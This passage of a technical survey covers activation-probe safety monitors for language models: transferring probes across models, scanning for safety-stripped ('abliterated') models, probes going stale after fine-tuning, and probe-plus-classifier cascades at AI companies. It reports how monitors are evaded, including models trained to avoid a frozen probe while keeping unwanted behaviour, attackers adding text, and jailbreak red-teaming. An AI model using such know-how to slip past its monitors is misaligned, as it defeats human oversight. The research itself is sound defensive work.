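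Smaller or weaker models sometimes had noisier activations. The team observed that the rules could compensate for this because they combine several elements, like an ensemble (a group of classifiers whose outputs are combined). Whether they do depends on the rule. Suppose noise lowers the chance of detecting each element in a harmful conversation from 95% to 85%, and the errors are independent. The rule "Threaten AND taxation" then catches 72% of tax scams instead of 90%, because it needs both elements. A group of three alternatives joined by OR still succeeds more than 99% of the time if all three are present. AND does reduce false alarms. If noise makes each of two elements appear falsely in 10% of harmless conversations, a rule that needs both misfires in only 1%.

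The team chose attention outputs from layers 13 to 26 based on experiments with Mistral-7B only. The best layers in other models may be quite different. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) found that the layer that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 33 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, or roughly 40% and 80% of the way up. An operator who copied the Mistral-7B setting to another model without testing it might get a worse detector and wrongly blame the rules.

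### How far the comparison with Snort and YARA holds

Every copy of YARA matches a byte pattern in the same way, so when a researcher publishes a rule's false alarm rate on a public collection of files, anyone who tests the rule on that collection will get the same rate.

The same GAVEL rule can give different results with different detectors. Suppose two companies use the same rule, "threaten AND taxation", with a threshold of 0.5 for each element, and test it on the same scam message. Both detectors score "taxation" well above the threshold, but the first company's detector gives "threaten" a probability of 0.71 and the second's gives it 0.44, so only the first company gets an alarm.

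Published error rates therefore apply to a rule used with a particular model, detector and set of thresholds. This also complicates the community editing that improves Snort rules over time. If a company sees many false alarms, the cause may be a poor rule or its own poor detector for "threaten". Adding a condition to the shared rule would fix the company's problem either way, but if the detector is the cause, the change would make the rule miss scams on everyone else's models.

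Sigma, a rule format that the GAVEL paper also mentions, is a closer parallel. A Sigma rule describes suspicious entries in computer logs, and software translates it into the query language of each organisation's log system. The rule works only if that system records the right information, so each organisation has to connect the shared rule to its own data. GAVEL's rules similarly have to be connected to each model's activations. Unlike a log entry, which is either present or absent, an activation event is a classifier's estimate.

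Even copies of one model can give slightly different measurements. Operators often store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and Messenger found that reducing Llama 3.1 8B from 16 bits to 4 changed measurements of safety-related concepts by up to 4.4%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies whether small numerical differences when a model runs affect the reliability of probes. Such differences matter most when a probability is close to its threshold.

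### What a standard would have to specify

GAVEL provides an initial vocabulary, a readable rule syntax and open code. Organisations that want comparable alarms would have to agree on much more, starting with which activation vector to copy.

| Item | What needs to be fixed |
|---|---|
| Reading point | The exact step. Gemma 2 rescales the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so "attention output" could mean the vector before or after rescaling. |
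| Layers | A rule for models of different depths. Alpman and Altun multiply the number of layers by 0.6, round the result and subtract 1, which gives layer 18 in a model with 32 layers and layer 28 in one with 48. |
| Input | The markers around each message and any standing text. Alpman and Altun switched off written reasoning and, on two models, fixed the date in the prompt. |
| Monitored text | Whether the monitor covers the user's messages, the answer, hidden reasoning and the results of tools. |
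| Window | Its length in characters or messages, since tokens differ between models. |
| Cognitive elements | A definition of each, with texts that should trigger it and similar texts that shouldn't. |
| Thresholds | How to choose them, for example by the false positive rate on a named set of harmless conversations. |
| Precision | The number format in which the model runs. |

The programs that run models would also need a common interface, so a monitor could request a vector by its agreed name instead of using separate code for each architecture.

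A log entry such as "Threaten, token 212" is of little use to another organisation, because its tokenizer may put a different word at token 212. A useful record would give the position in characters, the element and the version of its definition, the probability and the threshold, as well as the model, the detector and their versions. When a rule fires, the record should also list the events that satisfied it and the action that followed. An investigator could then work out whether two companies disagree about the policy or only detect one element differently.

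Even if developers agreed on all these settings, two models could still give different probabilities. A standard could therefore set a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR for each rule, measured on a shared set of harmful and harmless conversations. The test conversations would have to change regularly, or developers could train their detectors on them.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

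Instead of training a new detector, an engineer can try to translate the activations. Suppose a probe works on model A, and the engineer finds a table of numbers M and a constant vector c that convert model B's activations into approximate activations of model A:

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c

The engineer can then apply the old probe to the converted activations. With a linear probe, she can even build the conversion into the weights in advance:

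w·(M·h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

The toy probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1 gave the token "bomb" a score of 0.91 in a request for explosives. In a model that swaps the first two numbers of the activation, the token's activation is (0.1, 1.5, 0.8), and the old probe fails. The map swaps the first two weights, so the new weights are (−1, 2, 0.5). The weighted sum is then −0.1 + 3.0 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.3, and the score is 0.91 again.

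For real models, the engineer has to estimate the map by running the same texts through both. The texts don't need labels and don't have to be about misuse. *PRISM* (2026), for instance, fits its map on harmless inputs and uses it to transfer a behaviour-changing direction from a small model to a larger one in the same family.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps in both directions between small and large models of the same family. In a demanding test, they took an activation halfway through GPT-2 small, mapped it into GPT-2 medium and ran the rest of the larger model on it. The larger model's prediction error was 11% higher than in a normal run, and 39% higher when they mapped from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. Probes were less affected. On eight classification tasks, a probe from the smallest Pythia model,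 applied to mapped activations from a larger one, was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Alpman and Altun tested transfer between families, using all 30 ordered pairs of their six models. They fitted each map on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and allowed only a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. (For models of different widths, they used the closest equivalent.) A method called orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation R that makes the total squared distance between the two models' activations as small as possible:

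minimise Σ ‖R·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, with each model's average subtracted. The table gives the AUROC of concept vectors, the simplest kind of probe, and the number of labelled examples a probe trained on the new model would need to match the transferred one.

| Task | Trained on the new model | Transferred | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
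| XSTest (harmful or harmless prompts) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4 or fewer |
| hh-rlhf (Anthropic's safety data) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 19 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false statements) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 21 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 57 |
| Sycophancy (will the model give in to the user?) | 0.78 | 0.71 | not given |

The transfer works well, but as the last column shows, it only saves the engineer from labelling a few dozen examples. Alpman and Altun say that retraining takes little effort and is usually preferable when the original training texts are available. They recommend mapping when the texts have been deleted, privacy rules prevent their use, or an outside supplier owns them. GAVEL's excitation texts are public, so its users have little reason to map a detector instead of retraining it. But a company that can't share its private texts might still want to share a probe.

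Simple methods transferred best. On XSTest, concept vectors scored 0.97 after transfer and ordinary trained probes scored 0.91, apparently because trained probes rely on small details of the original model. More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences more closely than a rotation did, but they distorted the probe's direction and made detection worse. GAVEL's recurrent network is far more complex than either kind of probe, so these results are weak evidence that it would work after transfer to another model.

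Sycophancy is the hardest task in the table because the probe has to predict whether the new model will change its answer to please the user, and two models often react differently to the same prompt. A transferred probe is also easier to evade. When an attacker had 20 attempts to evade detection by adding text, the transferred probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the new model. Reading four layers instead of one raised the transferred probe's detection rate to 64%.

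The post on small models reports less favourable results. Classifiers moved from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B worked well, recognising sports news with 97% accuracy. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy fell to 71% for sports news and 64% for toxic text, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were smaller than most of Alpman and Altun's, and the maps between families weren't rotations, which may explain part of the difference. The project was also the author's first in the field.

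A layer in one model can correspond to several layers in another. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) introduces MATCHA, a map that combines several layers of one model to imitate each layer of another, but must first be trained. It is particularly effective for models of different families or depths, and limiting it to one source layer made its matches worse.

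### Describing activations by their distance from shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid learning a map between models. They choose a few hundred texts as anchors and run them through every model. For each new text, they then measure the angle between its activation u and each anchor's activation v:

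angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, a text is represented by 300 angles, whatever the model's width. Rotating all of a model's vectors or swapping their positions leaves the angles unchanged. Bakker and Louizos join the residual stream from all layers before measuring, to avoid choosing a layer. They train a probe on one model's angles and use it on another model's angles without further training.

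On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the same-model probes' margin over 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, but the loss varied widely between tasks. AUROC barely changed for predicting the right answer to two-choice MMLU exam questions, from 0.962 to 0.959, but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA. In a safety test on prompts from BeaverTails, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even after the team had selected the source probe that worked best on other models.

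Alpman and Altun tested the method on four of their own tasks and found that rotations did better, by 0.11 AUROC with trained probes and 0.19 with concept vectors. Rotations also need only one layer at run time instead of all of them. Alpman and Altun were testing a rival to their own approach, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Both methods require some preparation for each new model. The operator runs the anchor texts through the model, then fits a rotation or stores the anchors' activations. The operator also sets the thresholds using harmless conversations from the service to be monitored, because Alpman and Altun found that a threshold chosen on one kind of prompt raised far too many alarms on another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) advises operators to check that the texts used to align two models cover the monitor's subject.

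### One safety scan for many models

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) for a different job. It checks a whole model to see whether someone has removed its safety training. Models altered this way are common online. Some are made by "abliteration", which edits a model's weights to remove the direction associated with refusing requests. A company might install an altered model by accident, or an attacker might substitute one for the original.

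AMS runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. For each concept, AMS computes a concept vector, scores every prompt with it and measures how far apart the two groups' scores are:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / typical spread within a group

Dividing by the spread puts all models on the same scale, so AMS can use the same thresholds for every model. It passes a model with a separation above 3.5 and classifies one below 2 as critical. The prompts are also the same for every model, but AMS finds the layer and the direction again each time. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

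Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and also measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. Seven of them show what AMS can and can't detect:

| Model | Separation on harmful content | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, normal chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same model, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before chat training | 0.69 | 75% |
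| Gemma 2 9B, normal chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained not to refuse | 5.45 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, normal chat version | 1.39 | 95% |

Messenger tested the thresholds by leaving out one model at a time, recalculating the thresholds from the other 13, and classifying the model left out. AMS classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the true rate could be between about 45% and 88%. The pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out, so this supposedly universal threshold is not yet stable.

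Messenger argues that two of the four errors were mistakes in the labels. Mistral 7B was labeled a normal safe model but complied with nearly every harmful request, so flagging it was reasonable. The abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol were real misses. Both still separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally but answer the harmful ones anyway. A monitor for harmful conversations might therefore work on these models even though their safety training has failed.

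A second check compares a suspect model with a stored measurement of the original. The model passes if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's and its separation has changed by less than 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the abliterated Gemma. However, at the layer where AMS worked best on the original Gemma, the similarity was 0.83 and the change about 15%, which would pass. At other layers, the similarity fell as low as 0.70. DarkIdol passes both checks at any layer. The second check is also less portable, because it needs a measurement from a trusted copy of each model.

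### Translating activations into words

Words would be a natural common format for different models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match:

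error = ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

No one has to label what the activations mean. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language might be Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

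If every model had an autoencoder, a company could in principle apply the same written policy to descriptions of any model's activations. But the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer's description may include a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. A rule that depended on one detail, such as a gift card, could still raise false alarms.

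The method also requires far more training for each model than GAVEL does. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model whose activations they translate, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Researchers first train them on summaries, then train them together. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics cards. Running the method also takes a lot of computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

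They saw good transfer between differently trained versions of one model but did not study it carefully. The choice of layer also matters. In a test model with a hidden objective, an autoencoder just before the middle layer revealed the objective, while an autoencoder two thirds of the way up revealed only some of the resulting behaviors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that researchers could later train reconstructors to turn written descriptions into probes. An operator could then enter GAVEL's definition of "threaten" and get a probe for a particular model without any excitation texts. Someone would still have to train a reconstructor for each model.

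## Activation monitors after a model is updated

Companies usually keep changing a model after installing an activation monitor. They may compress the model to save memory or train it further for a particular customer. The monitor's probe keeps its old weights and still produces scores, but if the update has shifted the activations, the probe is stale, meaning its scores may be wrong without any error message appearing.

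*Do Safety Monitors Stay Reliable After an Update?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often ordinary updates make probes stale. Compression rarely reduced the probes' accuracy much, but further training caused a large loss of accuracy in nearly half of the tests.

### Quantization, LoRA and QLoRA

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has only 16, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. A model with seven billion parameters shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. Nearly every weight changes slightly, but the goal is to keep the model's answers the same.

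Engineers also use LoRA, the kind of adapter in the monitor that Oldfield and colleagues built, to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples). In its general form, it adds the product of two thin tables to a weight table W:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. The effect on the activations can still be large, because the added part acts on every token and later layers build on the result. An operator can keep B and A separate while the model runs or merge them into W permanently.

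QLoRA combines the two methods. The engineer first quantizes the model to 4 bits, then trains LoRA tables on top of it.

### How the benchmark works

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties of a prompt: harmfulness, personal information, high stakes and "refusal-compliance". The last probe uses data from XSTest and has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones with alarming words. Despite its name, it is a second detector of harmful requests and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse.

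Each property had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, 70% of them for training. The probes used the residual stream at the prompt's last token, at six layers. For each layer, Duan trained five probes on different random samples of the training data, then froze them.

Next came twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information. Three more were merged versions of the same adapters, and the last was a QLoRA adapter for safety. After each update, Duan ran the test prompts through the changed model and scored the new activations with the old probes. The full design has

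2 models × 4 properties × 12 updates × 6 layers × 5 probes = 2,880 test cells.

Three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. For each cell, Duan calculated

change in AUROC = AUROC after the update − AUROC before

and called a loss of at least 0.05 a "big drop". A probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 ranks 10 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 5. Duan also counted an "operational failure" whenever the AUROC ended up below 0.70.

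The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of cells, because thirty cells share each combination of model, property and update, and all the fine-tuning results come from four adapters on each of two models. Duan did repeat some of the adapter training with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by no more than 0.024.

### Rounding does little harm, but fine-tuning does a lot

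| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

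Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Separate and merged adapters caused big drops in almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the operator runs them.

The comparison that makes QLoRA look like the riskiest update is uneven, because Duan's QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety, whereas the LoRA rows average three kinds of training. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the experiment on two Qwen2.5 models, using the same kind of refusal training for LoRA and QLoRA. Ordinary probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC on the 3B model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7B model, and neither method was consistently worse. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by less than 0.005 on the 7B model but by up to 0.036 on the 3B model.

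Changing only the number format or the batch size (how many texts the hardware processes together) has an even smaller effect. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that such changes flipped 0.076% of probe verdicts on prompts. The one severe exception was Gemma-3-4B, which produced values too large for a common 16-bit format, so the activations at three of the four layers tested became invalid. An operator should therefore check a probe briefly even after a purely numerical change.

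### Which probes suffer most

| Property | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR | Median change in TPR at 5% FPR | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | not given here | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 8% |

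These shares include quantization, which accounts for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, 82% to 86% of the personal-information cells had a big drop.

The drop in detection at low false positive rates matters more to an operator than the change in AUROC. The high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 AUROC at the median, but their true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The 1% figures are rough because a test set of about 300 prompts has only about 150 negatives, so the threshold depends on one or two of them.

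Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level feature, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness. Some of the adapters were also trained on text containing personal information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a later experiment the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC after each of the three updates tested, including safety training.

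The good result for refusal-compliance is less certain. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily make its monitor outdated, but this probe classifies prompts rather than behaviour. Bakker and Louizos, who also used XSTest and the same six layers, found losses of 0.05 to 0.10 after refusal training.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUROC can't detect an update that lowers harmful prompts' scores below the alarm threshold but leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. For example, the toy probe has weights (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.8. If an update adds (−0.6, 0.5, 0) to every activation, every weighted sum falls by 1.7. The explosives prompt goes from 2.3 to 0.6, so its score drops from 0.91 to 0.65 and it no longer triggers the alarm. The pizza prompt's weighted sum falls by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

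*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result, except that the scores rose. It tests probes on models that had been trained much more heavily, on 800,000 examples written with the help of a stronger model. On XSTest, AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 in any of the four model families. But with the threshold unchanged, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 29% to 42% on the original models.

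The stable AUROC is surprising because the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so an update can move them far in other directions without affecting the score. The angle of rotation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe on the updated model. These results may differ from Duan's partly because these probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens and used layers selected for accuracy.

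### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

When an old probe fails on an updated model, the model may still represent the property in a different direction, or it may no longer represent it clearly. Duan tested this by training new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. If an old probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.72, for example, a new probe with that recovery would reach about 0.847. In most of these cases, then, the updated model still represented the property, but in a different direction from the one the old probe used.

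*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same pattern in small models. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but a map between the old and new activations restored it.

Another of Dingeto's experiments shows that a signal can also fade. He trained a small model to keep certain words easy for a probe to detect, then continued training without that requirement. Within 250 steps, the AUROC of newly trained probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.85, and it later approached the level for an ordinary model. If a new probe can't find the information, adjusting an old one won't recover it.

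### Realignment without labels

If the signal has only moved, an engineer can convert the new activations back into the form that the old probe expects. This resembles mapping between different architectures, but the two models are versions of each other and have the same layers and vector sizes. Duan's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts that are not in the monitor's test data. Nobody has to label them.
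2. Run every prompt through the original model and the updated one, and copy the activation at the monitor's layer from each. This gives pairs of an old activation h and a new activation h′.
3. Fit a table of numbers A that makes A·h′ as close as possible to h across all the pairs.
4. When the updated model is in use, multiply each new activation by A and give the result to the old probe, which computes σ(w·(A·h′) + b).

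One map works for every probe at the same layer. The engineer needs the original model or saved activations from it, so a company that has deleted both can't use this method.

Duan tested the method on 216 cells, together with more expensive repairs such as recalibrating the scores or retraining the probe. In 105 cells the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair. Realignment was sufficient in all of the other 111:

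| Property | Cells repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 |

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. The results were much better than this lenient standard required. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original level. When Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation instead of a fitted map, the probes performed much worse, so the method depends on matching the same prompt in both models.

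The form of the map matters too. Dingeto used about 7,000 pairs and found that a rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching the activations in some directions.

Bakker and Louizos try to keep probes from going stale instead of repairing them afterward. Their probes, which use the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example texts, lost at most 0.012 AUROC on the 7B model after refusal training and 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3B model. Combining six layers probably helped, since a version that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in most tests on the 7B model.

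### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained a predictor to estimate the change in AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs include the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes of activations. Duan tested the predictor on groups left out of the training data, one at a time, and compared it with simple averages of similar cells. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order from worst to best is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

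| Left out of training | Best simple average | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor beat the averages by the margin of 0.05 that Duan had set in advance, except when the model was new. Most of its accuracy came from basic facts about the update, the property and the layer. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

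### What a shared rule set needs after an update

Duan's percentages may not apply to GAVEL or to a large commercial model. Duan tested linear probes on two small models, and every update kept the architecture. The probes used only the last token of the prompt, while GAVEL follows the text a model generates. In a small check on 12 cells, Duan found that probes on answers lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

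An operator of GAVEL has good reason to revalidate its detector after every fine-tune, because a shared rule can stop working if the detector misses just one concept. The rule for e-commerce scams requires three elements, including "personal information", the kind of property whose detection degraded most in Duan's tests. If the detector stops recognising that element, the rule never fires, and the operator may mistake the lack of alerts for a fall in fraud.

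The model's own refusals can weaken in the same update. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which fewer than 100 steps of training on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained to lower the monitor's score can also learn to evade the monitor. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models soon learned to avoid setting off a frozen probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour.

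To revalidate a rule set, an operator can run the same harmful and harmless conversations through the model before and after each update. The operator should compare every rule's TPR and FPR at the thresholds in use, as well as individual verdicts. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, average accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. If only the scores have shifted, new thresholds may be enough. Otherwise, the operator can try realignment or retrain the classifier on newly recorded activations.

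A hosting company that gives each of 200 customers a separate LoRA adapter has 200 slightly different models to test, all built on the same original. Duan's predictor did well on new updates to familiar models, so it could help such a company decide which ones to test first.

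## Activation monitors in use at AI companies

A company that develops its own language model has the weights, staff and user traffic to rebuild a probe whenever the model changes. Anthropic uses a probe to detect conversations in which Claude might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and, eventually, people.

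Anthropic and Google both use a cascade in which a language model examines only the cases that a probe passes to it.

### Anthropic: a probe in front of a text classifier

Anthropic's system builds on *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which describes classifiers trained on artificial examples. These examples were generated using a "constitution", a written description of harmful and acceptable content. One classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. Together they increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

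The exchange classifier, which checks each answer alongside its prompt, was harder to fool than the two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that it used 1.5 times as much compute, because a version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to check every answer. They then reduced the compute in two steps.

The first step was a cascade of two language models. A model about a third the size of the Haiku classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. If running the Haiku classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

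1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small model accounts for 77% of this total, so it was the obvious part to replace. The second step was to put a linear probe in its place. For a protected model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In production, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost becomes

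0 (approximately) + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.43, the same reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A dangerous answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving them a low score.

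Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token's error a weight that depends on the probe's own score at that point:

weight at token t = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z is the probe's weighted sum before the sigmoid function. If z is −2, −1 and 3 at three points in a harmful answer, the third point gets nearly 98% of the weight, so the low scores at the first two add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm. This suits a monitor that cuts off the answer as soon as it raises an alarm.

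The team also averages z over 16 tokens during training, so one odd word can't trigger an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information from a model. They set the classifiers and the probe to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. At that setting, the probe stopped almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier and more than the smaller language model. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse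 requests by itself.

When the probe passes on an exchange, the final score combines both detectors:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 44%. The classifier can override the probe, but only when its score is fairly far from zero.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The combination also did better than a pair of text classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no compute. On the attack data, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. This supports the argument that activation monitors and text monitors make different mistakes. Unlike the work on pairs of models by Gorbett and colleagues, this study compares a probe with text classifiers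 on the same conversations. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which weakens the evidence. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, though, so this probably made little difference to that pair.

### What the probe improved at Anthropic

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Cost is relative to the separate prompt and answer classifiers.

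| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The traffic figures in the last row come from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations without acting on them. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 500 of those, or roughly 1%.

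Anthropic compares its new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. This comparison overstates how much the probe helps innocent users, because Anthropic's newer version of the two separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models, neither of which uses a probe, refused less than the final system. The probe's clear benefit is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

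The evidence for better protection is weaker. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single attack strategy that would make Claude answer eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. At the rate they found them in the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference between the final system and the exchange classifier could easily be due to chance.

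No tester found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. No tester found one against the cascade of two language models during its test either, but experts outside the paid programme later broke that system with a lot of work and automated tools.

Attackers may also get worse answers when they disguise a request. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scatter a question over many fragments and have the model obscure its answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The large difference between the two is worrying because a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

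### Google DeepMind: a short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues built probes that examine prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings guided the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users. Cyberattack requests are hard for a monitor to detect because they can look much like ordinary security work. Security experts therefore labelled both attack prompts and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit company Equifax happened. The team also used real user traffic, training the probes on ordinary requests from one Google product and testing them on requests from another.

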